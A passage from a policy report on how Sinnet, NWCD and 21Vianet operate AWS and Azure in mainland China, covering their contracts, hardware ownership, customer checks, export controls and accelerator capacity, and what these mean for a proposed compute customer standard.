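According to a November 2015 filing, a Sinnet subsidiary agreed to rent data-centre racks to Amazon Connect Technology Services (Beijing), a wholly owned Amazon company, for five years from January 2017. The contract was worth between about 20 million and 401 million yuan over the five years. The upper figure equalled 92% of Sinnet's 2014 revenue. The subsidiary had to deliver racks ready for equipment to be installed and tested, so the servers would probably have been Amazon's. But Sinnet and Amazon changed their roles before the lease was due to begin.

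### The August 2016 agreement

On 1 August 2016 Sinnet became the operator of the Beijing region, and all customer agreements, new and existing, were now with Sinnet. It took on customer support, billed for the whole service and issued the fapiao, the official Chinese tax invoice. Prices stayed the same, and AWS promised customers that the service would too.

AWS cited China's evolving telecom regulations as the reason but did not name a particular rule. Five months earlier, MIIT's new catalogue had brought cloud services under the IDC licence. An Amazon company selling computing directly to customers would have been hard to fit into that system.

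Sinnet (光环新网) published the main terms of its operating agreement with Amazon's Beijing company in *关于与亚马逊通技术服务（北京）有限公司签署授权公司提供并运营北京区域 AWS 云服务的《运营协议》之公告* (2016). The Amazon company authorised Sinnet to run the infrastructure and the cloud platform, using Sinnet's facilities in and around Beijing, and to sell AWS services to customers in China. Sinnet is responsible to those customers and pays Amazon for technical services, support and the authorisation.

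So customers pay Sinnet, and Sinnet pays Amazon. Because the notice contains no percentage, fee or formula, it doesn't show which company earns more from the region. Sinnet would look like a substantial operator if it kept most of the revenue, and more like a billing agent if its margin were thin.

The agreement had an initial term of two years and renews for a year at a time unless the companies agree otherwise. If they have never changed this, it is now in its ninth one-year renewal. Sinnet warned investors that a change in Amazon's business policy could affect the agreement. It also said it did not expect its main business to become dependent on Amazon. Sinnet had its own data-centre business, but the cloud service it was about to sell ran on Amazon's technology.

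The companies signed on Saturday, 30 July, and Sinnet took over the following Monday. Either they had prepared the handover well in advance, or mostly the same people kept running the machines, or both.

### The sale of the Beijing hardware

In November 2017 Sinnet announced that it would buy some of Amazon's assets in Beijing for up to 2 billion yuan, then about $301 million. It would buy the assets, which included servers and other IT equipment, in instalments, according to TechNode's *New cyber security law prompts Amazon to sell part of its China* (2017). Sinnet's annual report summary, *2017 年年度报告摘要* (光环新网, 2018), confirms the agreement and the price limit, and describes the company as authorised to operate the Beijing region independently.

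AWS described what it sold to Sinnet as "certain physical infrastructure assets". It also said that it still owned the intellectual property for its services worldwide, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Amazon sells hardware to Chinese cloud partners to comply with local laws*. Some coverage made the sale sound bigger than it was. Fortune's *Amazon Is Selling Its Cloud Services in China to a Local Partner* (2017), a Reuters story, reported that Sinnet would buy AWS's public cloud unit in China. AWS's version fits Sinnet's own description of an asset sale better.

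*China's Sinnet Technology Inks USD301 Mln Deal to Provide Cloud Services* (Tang, 2017) describes the sale agreement as a framework. The 2 billion yuan was a ceiling, so Sinnet may have paid less. The list of assets is also incomplete, since *Amazon Agrees to Sell Some Cloud Assets to Chinese Partner* (Data Center Knowledge, 2017) mentions servers and other "operational assets" that Sinnet did not specify.

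The legal reason for the sale is less clear. Sinnet said it wanted to comply with Chinese rules and improve the security and quality of the service. An AWS spokesman said in China Daily's *Sinnet to buy cloud hardware from Amazon* (2017) that Chinese law forbids foreign companies from "owning or operating certain technology" used to provide cloud services. TechNode linked the sale to new cybersecurity rules.

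The telecom licensing rules mainly restrict who may own the operating company, so a ban on foreign ownership of equipment would go beyond them. White & Case describe foreign investors who own data-centre equipment and lease it to a Chinese licence holder. AWS may have read the new cybersecurity rules cautiously, or officials may have privately asked for more than the published rules required.

Because of the sale, Sinnet probably owns much of the equipment that was in the Beijing region in 2017. The sale is much weaker evidence of who owns a thousand accelerators that a customer might rent there today, because most of those would have arrived later. In 2021 the region gained a third availability zone, a separate group of data centres within the region. A company profile published by AmCham Shanghai, the city's American chamber of commerce, presents this as part of AWS's growing commitment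 to China but doesn't make clear who bought the machines.

In its current customer agreement, Sinnet describes the region's servers and facilities as "within our control", but a company could say this of servers it leases, so the wording doesn't show that Sinnet owns the servers.

### Ningxia and the ownership of NWCD

NWCD was the operator in Ningxia from the start, so there were no customer contracts to hand over. Amazon Web Services (2017) introduced NWCD at the December launch as a licensed data-centre and cloud company founded in 2015.

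NWCD or an affiliate probably also owned the original data centres. An Amazon spokesman said that NWCD's affiliates had built the infrastructure to AWS's specifications, according to CGTN's *Amazon's cloud unit expands in China, with new partner in Ningxia*. AWS describes the infrastructure as NWCD's own on its current Chinese website. But "infrastructure" might mean only the buildings and power supply, so neither statement establishes who owns the servers. NWCD planned a second phase of the region in 2021.

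Edward Tian founded NWCD, according to Capacity Media. The Ningxia government supported the project, and Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, said AWS was undertaking it jointly with the government and NWCD. These facts don't establish who owns NWCD today.

In 2017, Chinese law generally barred IDC companies from having foreign shareholders, apart from qualified investors from Hong Kong and Macao. NWCD's registered owners were therefore probably Chinese, though a foreign investor could still have controlled the company by contract.

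Sinnet is listed in Shenzhen, so it must disclose contracts of this size to investors. No comparable NWCD filing has been found, either on its shareholders or on what it pays Amazon.

### The seller and the "Technical Providers"

The current customer agreements make it fairly clear that AWS has very little contractual role in providing services in Ningxia but a larger technical one. Data Center Knowledge's *AWS Announces New China Region, but AWS Isn’t the Provider* concluded that AWS had very little to do with providing those services, which is too strong about the technology. Sinnet and NWCD, which calls itself Western Cloud Data, have separate but nearly identical agreements with the same section numbers, both last updated on 13 January 2025.

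Under section 1.1, the operator provides the service using technology that the "Technical Providers" develop and maintain. In Beijing these are Amazon Connect Technology Services (Beijing) and its affiliates, and in Ningxia they are Amazon Cloud Technology Services (Ningxia) and its affiliates. "Affiliates" probably includes the American parent.

Amazon's companies are not parties to either agreement, and customers get no contractual rights against them, but the agreements still protect them. Section 7 requires a customer to defend and compensate Amazon's companies if the customer's use of the service leads to a claim by someone else. Section 9 limits what Amazon's companies might owe the customer.

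Under section 7.1, if a third party's claim leads to a subpoena or similar order, the customer has to pay for the time that Sinnet's and Amazon's staff spend responding. Whoever drafted this evidently thought that a court or claimant might seek information from Amazon as well as Sinnet, which is relevant to a compute customer standard.

### Identity checks

Section 2.1 requires every account to have a valid email address and at least one valid form of identification. The customer must give the operator enough documents to verify the customer's identity, such as a business licence for a company or a government-issued ID for a person. The customer must also promptly report any change in its identity and send new documents. If it does not, the operator can restrict, suspend or close the account.

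This covers much of the first two duties in a compute customer standard, which are to identify the customer and verify its answers. The clause does not mention the customer's owners or the headquarters of its ultimate parent. Sinnet could presumably ask about them, since it decides which documents are sufficient, but the agreement does not require it to.

Another gap is that people can use the service through someone else's account. Section 2.5 makes the customer responsible for what these end users do, and section 6.4 forbids reselling the service. A company that rented 1,000 accelerators and secretly resold the time to another developer would break the agreement, but Sinnet's check of its business licence would not reveal the resale.

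It is also unclear who checks a customer's business licence, which might go to Sinnet's staff, NWCD's staff or an automated system built by Amazon. One Chinese account covers both regions, and each operator reserves the right to verify the customer. NWCD's *Amazon Web Services Site Terms* show that the company runs the AWS China website, where new customers request an account, while Amazon's companies or their suppliers own the site's software.

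Each operator also checks the ICP filings and licences of customers in its own region, as Chinese law requires.

### Suspension and termination

Section 4.1 of the agreement lets the operator suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer has broken the law, failed to pay or put the service at risk. It can also suspend a customer whose use is "abnormal", a word the agreement does not define. A very large training run by a company with no obvious reason for one might count. The operator can also suspend a customer because the other region's operator has done so. Customers agree that the two operators may tell each other about suspensions.

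Sinnet already has the contractual power to cut off a customer who fails a check, so a compute customer standard would not need to create that power.

The operator can end the agreement without a reason on 30 days' notice. Under section 5.2, it can also end the agreement immediately if its relationship with a partner that supplies software, hardware, facilities or other technology expires or terminates, or requires the operator to change how it runs or provides the technology. Amazon is the obvious partner, though the clause does not name it.

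If Washington barred Amazon from supporting the Beijing platform, Sinnet could end its customers' agreements the same day. Customers who have paid normally get 30 days after termination to retrieve their data, but under section 5.3 they lose that right when the operator terminates immediately. A developer two months into a three-month training run could lose the partly trained model unless it had kept a copy elsewhere.

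The clause gives Amazon some indirect influence. Amazon cannot end a customer's agreement because it is not a party to it. But if Amazon made stricter customer checks a condition of supplying the technology, Sinnet would have contractual grounds to end agreements that did not fit the new conditions. Whether this would make Amazon a provider under a common standard is a separate legal question.

If the operator changed, existing customers would not have to sign new contracts. Under section 11.1, they consent in advance to the operator transferring the agreement to another company, and notice is enough to make the transfer effective. The new company would still need its own IDC licence.

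### Chinese law and foreign export rules

Chinese law governs both agreements, and the Chinese-language version prevails over any translation. Disputes go to three arbitrators at the China International Economic and Trade Arbitration Commission in Beijing, whose decision is final.

Section 11.6 requires each party to comply with "all applicable" sanctions and with import, export and re-export controls, but does not mention American law. The American rule that lets some advanced chips into China under licence requires the company receiving them to check its customers. Sinnet might rely on section 11.6 to turn away a customer who would put it in breach of such a condition. If the customer objected, arbitrators applying Chinese law would have to decide whether the American condition was "applicable", and they might well be reluctant to say that it was.

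The same section makes the customer solely responsible for ensuring that its use of the service complies with export rules. Sinnet therefore agrees to follow the rules that apply to it, but does not promise to screen customers for a foreign government.

### Separate accounts, shared software

One Chinese account gives access to both the Beijing and Ningxia regions, but each region has its own agreement, bill and fapiao. AWS said at the Ningxia launch that the Chinese partners operate both regions separately from all other AWS regions.

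This separation makes it harder to follow one customer across borders. A Chinese account does not work abroad, so a company's rentals in Beijing and Singapore share no login. Someone would have to connect them by matching names or registration documents, which could fail if the company used a differently named subsidiary in Singapore and the subsidiary's owner was unknown.

The software is much less separate. Amazon Web Services tells developers that its programming interfaces and tools are the same in China as elsewhere, so they can deploy applications there without extra training. Under the customer agreements, Amazon's companies maintain the technology, but the agreements do not show who installs an update in Beijing or whether an Amazon engineer can log in to a running system to install it.

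Sinnet and NWCD have separate customer-service telephone numbers, but the agreements also refer to advice, tools and other material from the Technical Providers' personnel. So Amazon's staff probably deal with some customers directly, though perhaps only with large ones or on difficult problems.

### Who does what

| Function | Who performs it | What the filings, announcements and agreements leave open |
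|---|---|---|
| Telecom licence | Sinnet in Beijing, NWCD in Ningxia | The exact scope of each licence |
| Customer contract | Sinnet in Beijing, NWCD in Ningxia; Amazon is not a party | How much say Amazon has over the terms |
| Identity check | Sinnet and NWCD, under section 2.1 of their agreements | Whose staff or software examines the documents, and whether anyone checks who ultimately owns the customer |
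| Billing | Sinnet and NWCD, each for its own region | How much Sinnet pays Amazon, and what NWCD's payment terms are |
| Hardware | Sinnet agreed to buy servers and other equipment in Beijing from Amazon in 2017; NWCD's affiliates built the Ningxia infrastructure | Who owns the Ningxia servers, and who owns machines added later in either region, including accelerators |
| Software updates | Amazon's companies develop and maintain the platform | Who installs updates, and whether Amazon's engineers have access to running systems |
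| Support | Sinnet and NWCD, with guidance and expertise from AWS | How often Amazon's staff deal with customers directly, and what they can see when they do |

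## Azure in China: what 21Vianet and Microsoft each do

21Vianet runs Azure in mainland China and signs the customers, using technology it licenses from Microsoft. A Chinese company has sold the service since it opened there in 2014, so Microsoft never had to hand over customer contracts as Amazon did in 2016. The contracts and payments are fairly well documented, but the ownership of the servers and the work of Microsoft's engineers are not.

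### The companies behind the 21Vianet name

"21Vianet" can mean at least three companies. Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology operates Azure and contracts with customers. Microsoft says Blue Cloud is wholly owned by Beijing 21Vianet Broadband Data Center. VNET Group, which is listed on Nasdaq in New York, is above both in the corporate structure. VNET is mainly a data-centre business. It operates in more than 30 Chinese cities and says it has over 7,000 customers for hosting and related services.

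VNET, then called 21Vianet Group, listed four Chinese variable interest entities in its annual report for 2020. These are companies that it controlled by contract without holding shares. Beijing 21Vianet Broadband probably belongs to one of the four. The group warned investors that contracts might give it less effective control than shares would. If the Chinese government found that the structure broke its foreign-investment rules, the group could face severe penalties or have to give up the businesses.

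Azure's operator therefore seems to depend on two sets of contracts, one that gives it Microsoft's technology and another that ties it to its listed parent, VNET. Sinnet, by contrast, is itself listed in Shenzhen. VNET has to file reports with the American securities regulator, which gives Washington a way to get information about the company that it doesn't have with Sinnet. But those reports are for investors and don't identify the people who rent machines.

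On 13 May 2026, affiliates of the Chinese battery maker CATL signed an agreement to buy shares in VNET, according to a shareholders' ownership report on VNET's investor website. The seller appears to be Success Flow, an investor with about 455 million ordinary shares. VNET's founder, Sheng Chen, could tell Success Flow how to vote on certain matters, so a sale might reduce his influence, but it would not by itself change who operates Azure.

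### From two regions to five

Microsoft dates the first announcement to 2012 in a 2022 post and to 2013 in a 2018 post. The later date probably refers to the public preview, which Microsoft announced in May 2013. The full service opened in March 2014 with two regions. Office 365, Microsoft's online office software, followed in April, also with 21Vianet as the operator.

According to Microsoft, 21Vianet obtained a licence in August 2017 covering the internet resource collaboration service, China's category for cloud. Azure had already been on sale in China for more than three years, presumably under an ordinary data-centre licence.

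Microsoft does not say which 21Vianet company received the cloud licence. It could be Shanghai Blue Cloud or its parent, since MIIT can let a majority-owned subsidiary operate under its parent's licence. If the parent holds it, the licence and the customer contracts are held by different companies in the same group.

Microsoft and 21Vianet extended their partnership in March 2018. By then it had served more than 100,000 Chinese business customers on Azure, according to Yang's *Microsoft, 21Vianet Extend China Cloud Partnership*. Yang also mentions a 2017 policy under which only Chinese companies could operate cloud services and foreign firms had to find a qualified local partner. The article doesn't name the policy, so it is weak evidence that MIIT finalised its 2016 draft notice on cloud partnerships.

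The 2018 extension came during an expansion of Azure in China. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had announced in November 2017 that Azure's capacity there would triple in the first half of 2018. A fifth region, in northern China, opened to all customers on 1 March 2022 and, according to Microsoft, doubled the capacity of its cloud services in the country. The data centres are in eastern and northern China, more than 1,000 kilometres apart, so customers can keep a copy of their data far from the original.

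### Direct and indirect contracts

Large customers buy Azure under an Online Services Premium Agreement, which has a direct and an indirect form. Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*, a guide for companies entering China, describes both. The customer must have a legal entity in mainland China and normally commits to a minimum amount each year for three years.

In the direct form, the customer signs an agreement with 21Vianet and pays it, and 21Vianet issues the tax invoice. 21Vianet also owes the customer any credit due if the service fails too often, because the reliability promises in its *SLA for Virtual Machines* are part of that agreement.

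In the indirect form, the customer signs one agreement with 21Vianet and another with an intermediary, which Microsoft calls a partner. The partner advises the customer, sets all prices, issues invoices and collects payment. Microsoft says that neither it nor 21Vianet takes part in the pricing. Indirect customers see their usage in the same online portal as direct customers, so 21Vianet's systems presumably meter both in the same way.

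An indirect Azure customer has a contract with 21Vianet, the licensed operator, but gets its invoices from an intermediary, which may know much more than 21Vianet about the customer's business. The AWS agreements in Beijing and Ningxia have no such intermediary, so Sinnet or NWCD both contracts with the customer and bills it.

It is unclear whether 21Vianet or the partner checks an indirect customer's identity. Microsoft's playbook requires customers to comply with China's real-name rules but does not assign the check to either company. The legal duty probably falls on 21Vianet, because the 2017 licensing measures make the operator responsible for identity checks and 21Vianet has its own contract with every indirect customer. The partner might still collect the customer's business licence and pass it to 21Vianet, since the partner usually deals with the customer first.

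21Vianet runs a limited check when someone registers the organisation's login. Registration requires an internet domain and a code sent to a phone. This shows that the person controls the domain and the phone, but it's poor evidence of who owns the company.

Some companies may use Azure in China without appearing as customers. A company with a Chinese entity can hold an Azure subscription in its own name. AppInChina, a service firm, offers to deploy services under its own Chinese entity for foreign companies that don't have one, according to its guide, *The Complete Guide to Microsoft Azure China*. AppInChina and the client agree on billing and administrators' access beforehand. 21Vianet's customer would then be AppInChina, and checking AppInChina's business licence would not reveal which company is using the machines. 21Vianet might ask AppInChina for the client's name, but nothing in the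 guide or the playbook shows that it has to.

This is an ordinary commercial service, and most clients probably just want a website that loads quickly in China. But a developer could use the same arrangement to hide a large training run. Sinnet and NWCD forbid reselling in their agreements. It is unclear whether 21Vianet does too, or whether it would count this kind of hosting as resale.

### Ordering 1,000 accelerators

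The three-year premium agreement would be awkward for the hypothetical Chinese AI company that wanted 1,000 accelerators for three months, though it could sign anyway if it had other uses for Azure. Microsoft also mentions a standard agreement, which customers can later convert into a premium one, and online payment by Alipay or UnionPay.

Under any of these contracts, the company would probably run into a quota, because Azure limits how much of each service a subscription can use. A thousand accelerators would almost certainly exceed the default limit. To go above an adjustable limit, the customer has to file a support request at least three working days before it needs the extra capacity.

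For a compute customer standard, this quota request may be more useful than the identity check, because it comes just before a large rental and includes the rental's size. The identity check happens when the customer signs up, perhaps years before it trains a model. An operator could also use the quota request to ask what the machines are for. The operator would have to add up a customer's requests across all its subscriptions, since the customer could otherwise spread 1,000 accelerators over ten of them.

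Microsoft tells customers to send the request through Azure's support channel but doesn't say whether 21Vianet alone approves it. 21Vianet could presumably decide by itself if the decision depends only on how many machines are free, but if it also depends on Microsoft's plans for new equipment, Microsoft would hear about large customers too.

### Servers, updates and engineers

*Red Cloud Rising* (Ragland, McReynolds and colleagues, 2013), a research report for a US congressional commission on China, described parts of Microsoft's partnership with 21Vianet inaccurately. Ragland and colleagues published a corrected version in March 2014 after Microsoft gave them new information.

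Microsoft's playbook describes the data centres that host Azure in China as 21Vianet's, and *21Vianet to Operate Azure Cloud in China into 2018* (ITPro Today, 2015) likewise reports that 21Vianet hosts Microsoft's cloud in its own facilities. Microsoft has at least some say in how they are built. When the fifth region opened, Microsoft said that some of its measures to save water and cut carbon emissions would gradually be adopted there.

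It is unclear who owns the Azure servers. 21Vianet told investors in the 2020 report that customers of VNET's ordinary hosting business put their own equipment in its data centres. Azure could work the same way, with Microsoft or an affiliate owning the servers and 21Vianet supplying the space and power, but 21Vianet could equally have bought them. No purchase like Sinnet's 2017 deal for Amazon's equipment in Beijing has turned up.

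Amazon's sale is weak evidence that 21Vianet owns the machines, because the legal limits Amazon cited would apply to Microsoft too. But Amazon may have been more cautious than it needed to be.

It is just as unclear who installs software updates. The Chinese regions run on the same technology as Azure elsewhere but lack some of its services, a gap Microsoft says is narrowing. They are also physically separate, so someone has to transfer each new version to them. 21Vianet's staff might install software that Microsoft sends them, or Microsoft's engineers might install it through a remote connection. 21Vianet could also open a connection for each job, watch the engineers work and then close it. Microsoft's public documentation is consistent with all three arrangements. The licence agreement between the two companies presumably specifies which one they use, but it isn't public.

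The difference would matter to an inspector. Microsoft may know little about what happens inside a running region if it only sends software. But if its engineers log in regularly, they might be able to see which accounts use the most machines, even without opening customers' files.

Microsoft's engineers deal with some customers. Microsoft says that when a customer with premium support files a ticket, "a senior after-sales engineer from the technology licensor" (Microsoft) will contact the customer. The AWS agreements are less explicit, mentioning advice from Amazon's personnel but not when customers receive it.

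An engineer can answer a ticket without touching the live system, for example by asking the customer to send an error message or change a setting. Microsoft also states in the playbook that it has no access to customer data that 21Vianet hosts in mainland China. "Customer data" here seems to mean mainly what customers store, so the statement does not rule out access to the platform that assigns machines and meters their use. Some faults would be hard to fix without such access, particularly those in the platform itself.

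It remains unknown when Microsoft's engineers may access the live system and who supervises them if they do. 21Vianet would be the natural supervisor, since it operates the service and answers to MIIT for its security. Microsoft's *Azure in China datacenters* states that 21Vianet contractually requires its subcontractors to meet its privacy requirements, but does not identify Microsoft as a subcontractor.

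### Microsoft's retreat

Microsoft has been reducing its own presence in China. Reuters' *Microsoft retreats in China* reports that at least 15 of its branch offices and joint ventures there have closed in the past five years, based on corporate filings. Five company sources described a strategy of retreat. One said Microsoft had considered leaving in 2023 because some executives thought the political risk was too high for so little revenue, but it has no current plan to leave. Microsoft said in 2024 that China accounted for 1.5% of its global revenue.

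Microsoft's spokesperson did not address the 2023 discussions and said the company remained committed to the Chinese market. People familiar with the decision told Reuters that Microsoft stayed mainly because it had a profitable business serving Chinese companies that operate abroad and because it wanted access to Chinese engineers. Neither reason depends much on 21Vianet's regions, since the first mostly concerns Azure outside mainland China. American export controls have held back Microsoft's attempts to expand its AI and cloud businesses in China.

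The cuts reached the Azure unit in June 2026, when staff in Beijing and Shanghai received emails ending their jobs, according to *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs* (Feng, 2026). Feng spoke to five of the people affected. Two sources estimated that between 200 and 400 people would leave on 6 July, and several employees linked the cuts to tighter data rules in both countries. Microsoft confirmed only that it had offered eligible employees an optional transfer. The numbers therefore rest on unnamed sources, though the emails are better supported.

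These were Microsoft's employees, not 21Vianet's. Many may have worked on Azure globally and had little to do with the Chinese regions. If some did support 21Vianet, their work would have to go to 21Vianet's own staff or to Microsoft engineers elsewhere. Feng reports that Microsoft offered some of those affected a move to Canada. An engineer there would need remote access to do anything on the live system, and data rules make such access difficult.

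Microsoft's retreat also makes the company less likely to replace 21Vianet with a company of its own in the pilot areas. Doing so would require it to invest more in a market that some of its executives wanted to leave.

### How long the partnership lasts

The end date of the current agreement does not appear to be public. The 2015 renewal ran to 2018, according to ITPro Today. The companies extended it in March 2018 without disclosing the details, as Yang noted at the time, so it is unclear whether the agreement renews automatically, as Sinnet's agreement with Amazon does.

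The partnership seems to have continued into 2026. In April 2026, Simply Wall St carried a notice crediting VNET's finance executive, Peter Zhihua Zhang, with leading the company's "strategic partnership with Microsoft". 21Vianet also sells three-year agreements, which would be risky if its deal with Microsoft were about to expire. But it may have reserved the right to end those agreements early, as Sinnet and NWCD have.

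If Microsoft withdrew, 21Vianet would still have its licence and buildings. It would need another platform, and it warned in its annual report for 2020 that other suppliers might not be available or might not offer similar prices. VNET could fall back on its hosting business. Azure customers would have a harder time, because they built their systems for Microsoft's software and would have to move them to another cloud, possibly at short notice.

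## How much AI computing these regions could supply

Few AI developers would choose a partner-operated region to train a leading model today. AWS and Azure mostly advertise older accelerators in mainland China, and American export controls keep out the chips that developers now use for the largest models. No one publishes how many accelerators the regions hold, so estimates must rely on product lists and market data.

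### The accelerators on offer

The Beijing region used to keep up with the rest of AWS. In October 2017, when the V100 was Nvidia's latest chip, the region offered machines with up to eight of them, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P3 is now available in Amazon Web Services China (Beijing)* (2017). By June 2019 the Ningxia region also offered them, and AWS (2019) announced that it was cutting the price of one-year reservations by 30% to 40%.

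The later additions suit smaller jobs. AWS's *Introducing Amazon EC2 G4 is now available in Amazon Web Services China* (2020) announced machines with T4 chips, which are mainly for graphics and running finished models. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Inf1 instances based on Amazon Inferentia is now available* (2021) announced the April 2021 arrival of Amazon's own Inferentia chips, which are mainly for running finished models. The most recent accelerator announcement found for either region is from April 2024, when AWS (2024) introduced machines with up to eight A10G chips and recommended them for graphics and for models such as recommendation engines.

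We found no announcement of A100 or H100 machines in Beijing or Ningxia. Sinnet or NWCD might offer some privately to large customers, but they would probably advertise any they had.

Customers outside China have far better machines. In June 2026 AWS began offering machines in Mumbai with eight of Nvidia's much newer B200 chips and network links of up to 3,200 gigabits per second, according to its *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in the Asia Pacific (Mumbai)* (2026). The A10G machines in China reach 100 gigabits per second, and the V100 machines only 25. Machines that train one model together constantly exchange results, so slow links leave their chips idle.

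AWS's Chinese regions still get other new hardware. AWS's *Amazon EC2 C8gd and R8gd Instances Now Available* (2026) reports that Graviton4, Amazon's general-purpose processor, became available in Ningxia in March 2026. The delay therefore seems specific to accelerators.

Azure's capacity is harder to work out. Microsoft's *Virtual machine sizes overview* (2026) lists machines with V100, T4, A10 and A100 chips for Azure's Chinese regions. The A100 machines have up to four chips each, according to Microsoft's *NC A100 v4-series*. The overview leaves out the ND family, which Microsoft sells elsewhere for large training runs, and tells customers to check separately what each region has.

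The A100 entry may therefore not mean much. Microsoft's *Use an enterprise-grade service for the end-to-end machine learning lifecycle*, a Chinese price list, includes only one kind of accelerator, the V100, at 23.35 yuan an hour per chip. Microsoft scheduled its V100 machines for retirement in September 2025, later extended to 30 June 2027 in the China North 3 region. It recommends that customers move to A10 or T4 machines and does not suggest the A100, although that is the obvious choice for training models. A100s may be scarce in Azure's Chinese regions, or Microsoft may have copied the entry from its global documentation.

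### What American export rules allow

The pattern fits the export controls. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The V100 scores about 2,000. The rules also cover some slower chips, depending on their size, but not the V100, T4 or A10.

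These controls have covered the A100 since October 2022. If 21Vianet had A100s before then, it could have kept them, and China's other cloud companies may have done the same. Tencent Cloud lists A100 machines in Guangzhou, Shanghai, Beijing and Nanjing.

An American technology supplier gets no exemption for a region in China, because the chips would still be going to China. Amazon also could not avoid the rule by sending its own training chips, since the score depends on performance, regardless of manufacturer.

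The controls are not a complete ban. Sinnet or 21Vianet might qualify for some advanced chips under the earlier American rule on licensed exports, but nothing public shows that either has received any this way. They could also buy Chinese accelerators, but Amazon or Microsoft would then have to make its platform work with those chips, and neither appears to have done so.

### Market share

The three largest cloud companies in mainland China are all Chinese. Omdia's *Mainland China Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rises 26% in Q4 2025* (2026) estimates that customers spent $14.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the fourth quarter of 2025. Alibaba had 37% of the market, Huawei 17% and Tencent 10%. The remaining 36% went to all other providers, including the state telecom carriers and the licensed operators that sell AWS and Azure. Omdia's announcement gives no figure for AWS or Azure.

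AppInChina puts AWS's market share at 5.8% and its revenue at $519 million, but doesn't date either figure. They imply a total market of about $9 billion, much less than Omdia's figure for a single quarter of 2025. AppInChina's figures are therefore probably several years old, or measure something else.

A current market share would still be a poor guide to AI capacity, because cloud revenue also comes from websites, databases and storage. A provider could have a large share but few accelerators. A shortage of advanced AI computing hurt Tencent's position in the third quarter of 2025, according to a market summary in Intelligent CIO APAC.

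To judge whether these regions could support a large training run, an outsider would need to know how many accelerators each has, how many are in one place and connected by fast links, and how many are already reserved by other customers. The licensed operators must know all of this, and the technology suppliers probably know much of it.

### Training time on 1,000 chips

The hypothetical Chinese AI company's 1,000 accelerators give a sense of scale. Suppose they are A100s, and that training uses 40% of their theoretical peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Together they perform:

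1,000 × 312 trillion × 0.4 = about 1.25 × 10^17 operations a second

At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations takes about 93 days. A run of 10^26 operations takes a hundred times as long, about 25 years.

This calculation is illustrative and does not show that anyone can rent 1,000 A100s in Beijing, Ningxia or Azure's Chinese regions. The product lists suggest that it would be difficult. V100s are a more realistic choice, at least in China North 3, but each has a peak of about 125 trillion operations a second, so the same number would take two and a half times as long. At Azure's list price, 10^24 operations on V100s would cost about 130 million yuan. A well-funded developer could pay that, but finding 1,000 V100s in one place would be harder.

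The 40% figure is also high for these machines. It is realistic for a cluster with fast links, but the share could be much lower on the slower networks in AWS's Chinese regions.

### Reporting thresholds and identity checks

A compute customer standard would need a reporting threshold, which it could borrow from an existing law or proposal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26. Negotiators would probably start from these numbers, though none was designed as a reporting threshold for cloud sellers.

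| Training operations | Source of the number | Time on 1,000 A100s | Time on 1,000 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Draft treaty | 93 days | 231 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 2.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 25 years | 63 years |

If the reporting threshold were 10^26 operations, the operator of a region with about 1,000 A100s would never have a training run to report. Finishing a run of that size in 90 days would take roughly 100,000 A100s. Even at 10^25, one customer would have to use the whole cluster for two and a half years, and most developers would have moved to better chips by then.

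A threshold of 10^24 operations might occasionally matter. The hypothetical three-month rental would total about 9.9 × 10^23 operations, just under the threshold, and one more week would put it over.

The example also shows why thresholds of this kind are hard to apply. Operators bill for hours of use, not operations, and may not know how efficiently a customer's software runs. If the standard counted every chip at its theoretical peak, the same rental would total about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, clearly exceeding the threshold. A limit in accelerator-hours, adjusted for chip type, would be easier to apply.

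Identity checks, by contrast, apply when a customer opens an account, whatever it later rents. In these regions the standard would therefore work mainly through identification, verification and record-keeping. Chinese law already requires some of this, so the main addition would be finding out who ultimately owns the customer. Checking ownership for every small company with a website seems excessive, and a sensible standard might require it only for customers who rent more than a fairly small number of accelerators.

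A low number would also cover developers who adapt an existing model. Adapting a model takes much less computing than training one from scratch, so no threshold in the table is likely to cover these developers.

### Chinese companies in foreign regions

Chinese companies can find far more computing on American platforms outside China. The market-research firm International Data Corporation considers AWS and Azure strong competitors for Chinese companies' overseas business. It puts that market's five-year growth rate at over 30% a year, far above growth in China. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei are pursuing the same customers.

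ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the fashion retailer Shein rely on Azure to manage data in line with foreign rules, two company sources told Reuters. Three people said that serving Chinese companies abroad had become Microsoft's largest China-linked business by the mid-2020s, though two of them stressed that sales remained small by Microsoft's standards. Neither ByteDance nor Shein responded to questions.

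None of this shows that ByteDance or Shein trains large models on Azure. Storing customers' data in the right country takes only ordinary servers. Microsoft also sells Chinese companies access to Western AI models through Azure, including those of OpenAI, which does not serve China itself. These companies pay for a model's output and do not rent the accelerators that run it, so a standard written around machine rentals might not cover this use.

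The November rule now limits large rentals abroad but still allows substantial ones. Its limit of about 750 H100s is equivalent to roughly 330 of the B200s that AWS offers in Mumbai. A Chinese company could rent slightly fewer than 750 H100s without triggering the rule, provided no other Chinese customers were using the same data centre. At 40% of their peak, 750 H100s would complete 10^24 operations in about 39 days, less than half the time 1,000 A100s would need. Even under the new limit, a data centre in Mumbai or Singapore could be more useful to a Chinese company than anything AWS or Azure openly offers in mainland China.

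### How the capacity could change

Alibaba matters far more than the partner-operated regions, and large rentals on American platforms mostly happen abroad. These are reasonable grounds for giving the regions lower priority in enforcement, but a poor basis for deciding which companies a standard should cover.

The shortage of accelerators depends on export policy, which can change much faster than a treaty can. If Washington licensed more chips for China, and Beijing let companies buy them, the regions could expand quickly. They already have buildings, customers and a working platform, and Graviton4's arrival in Ningxia shows that new AWS hardware can still reach them. The US could also tighten its policy, leaving the regions with even fewer accelerators.

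Ownership could change too. Under the pilot, an Amazon company could become the seller in Beijing without adding a single accelerator.

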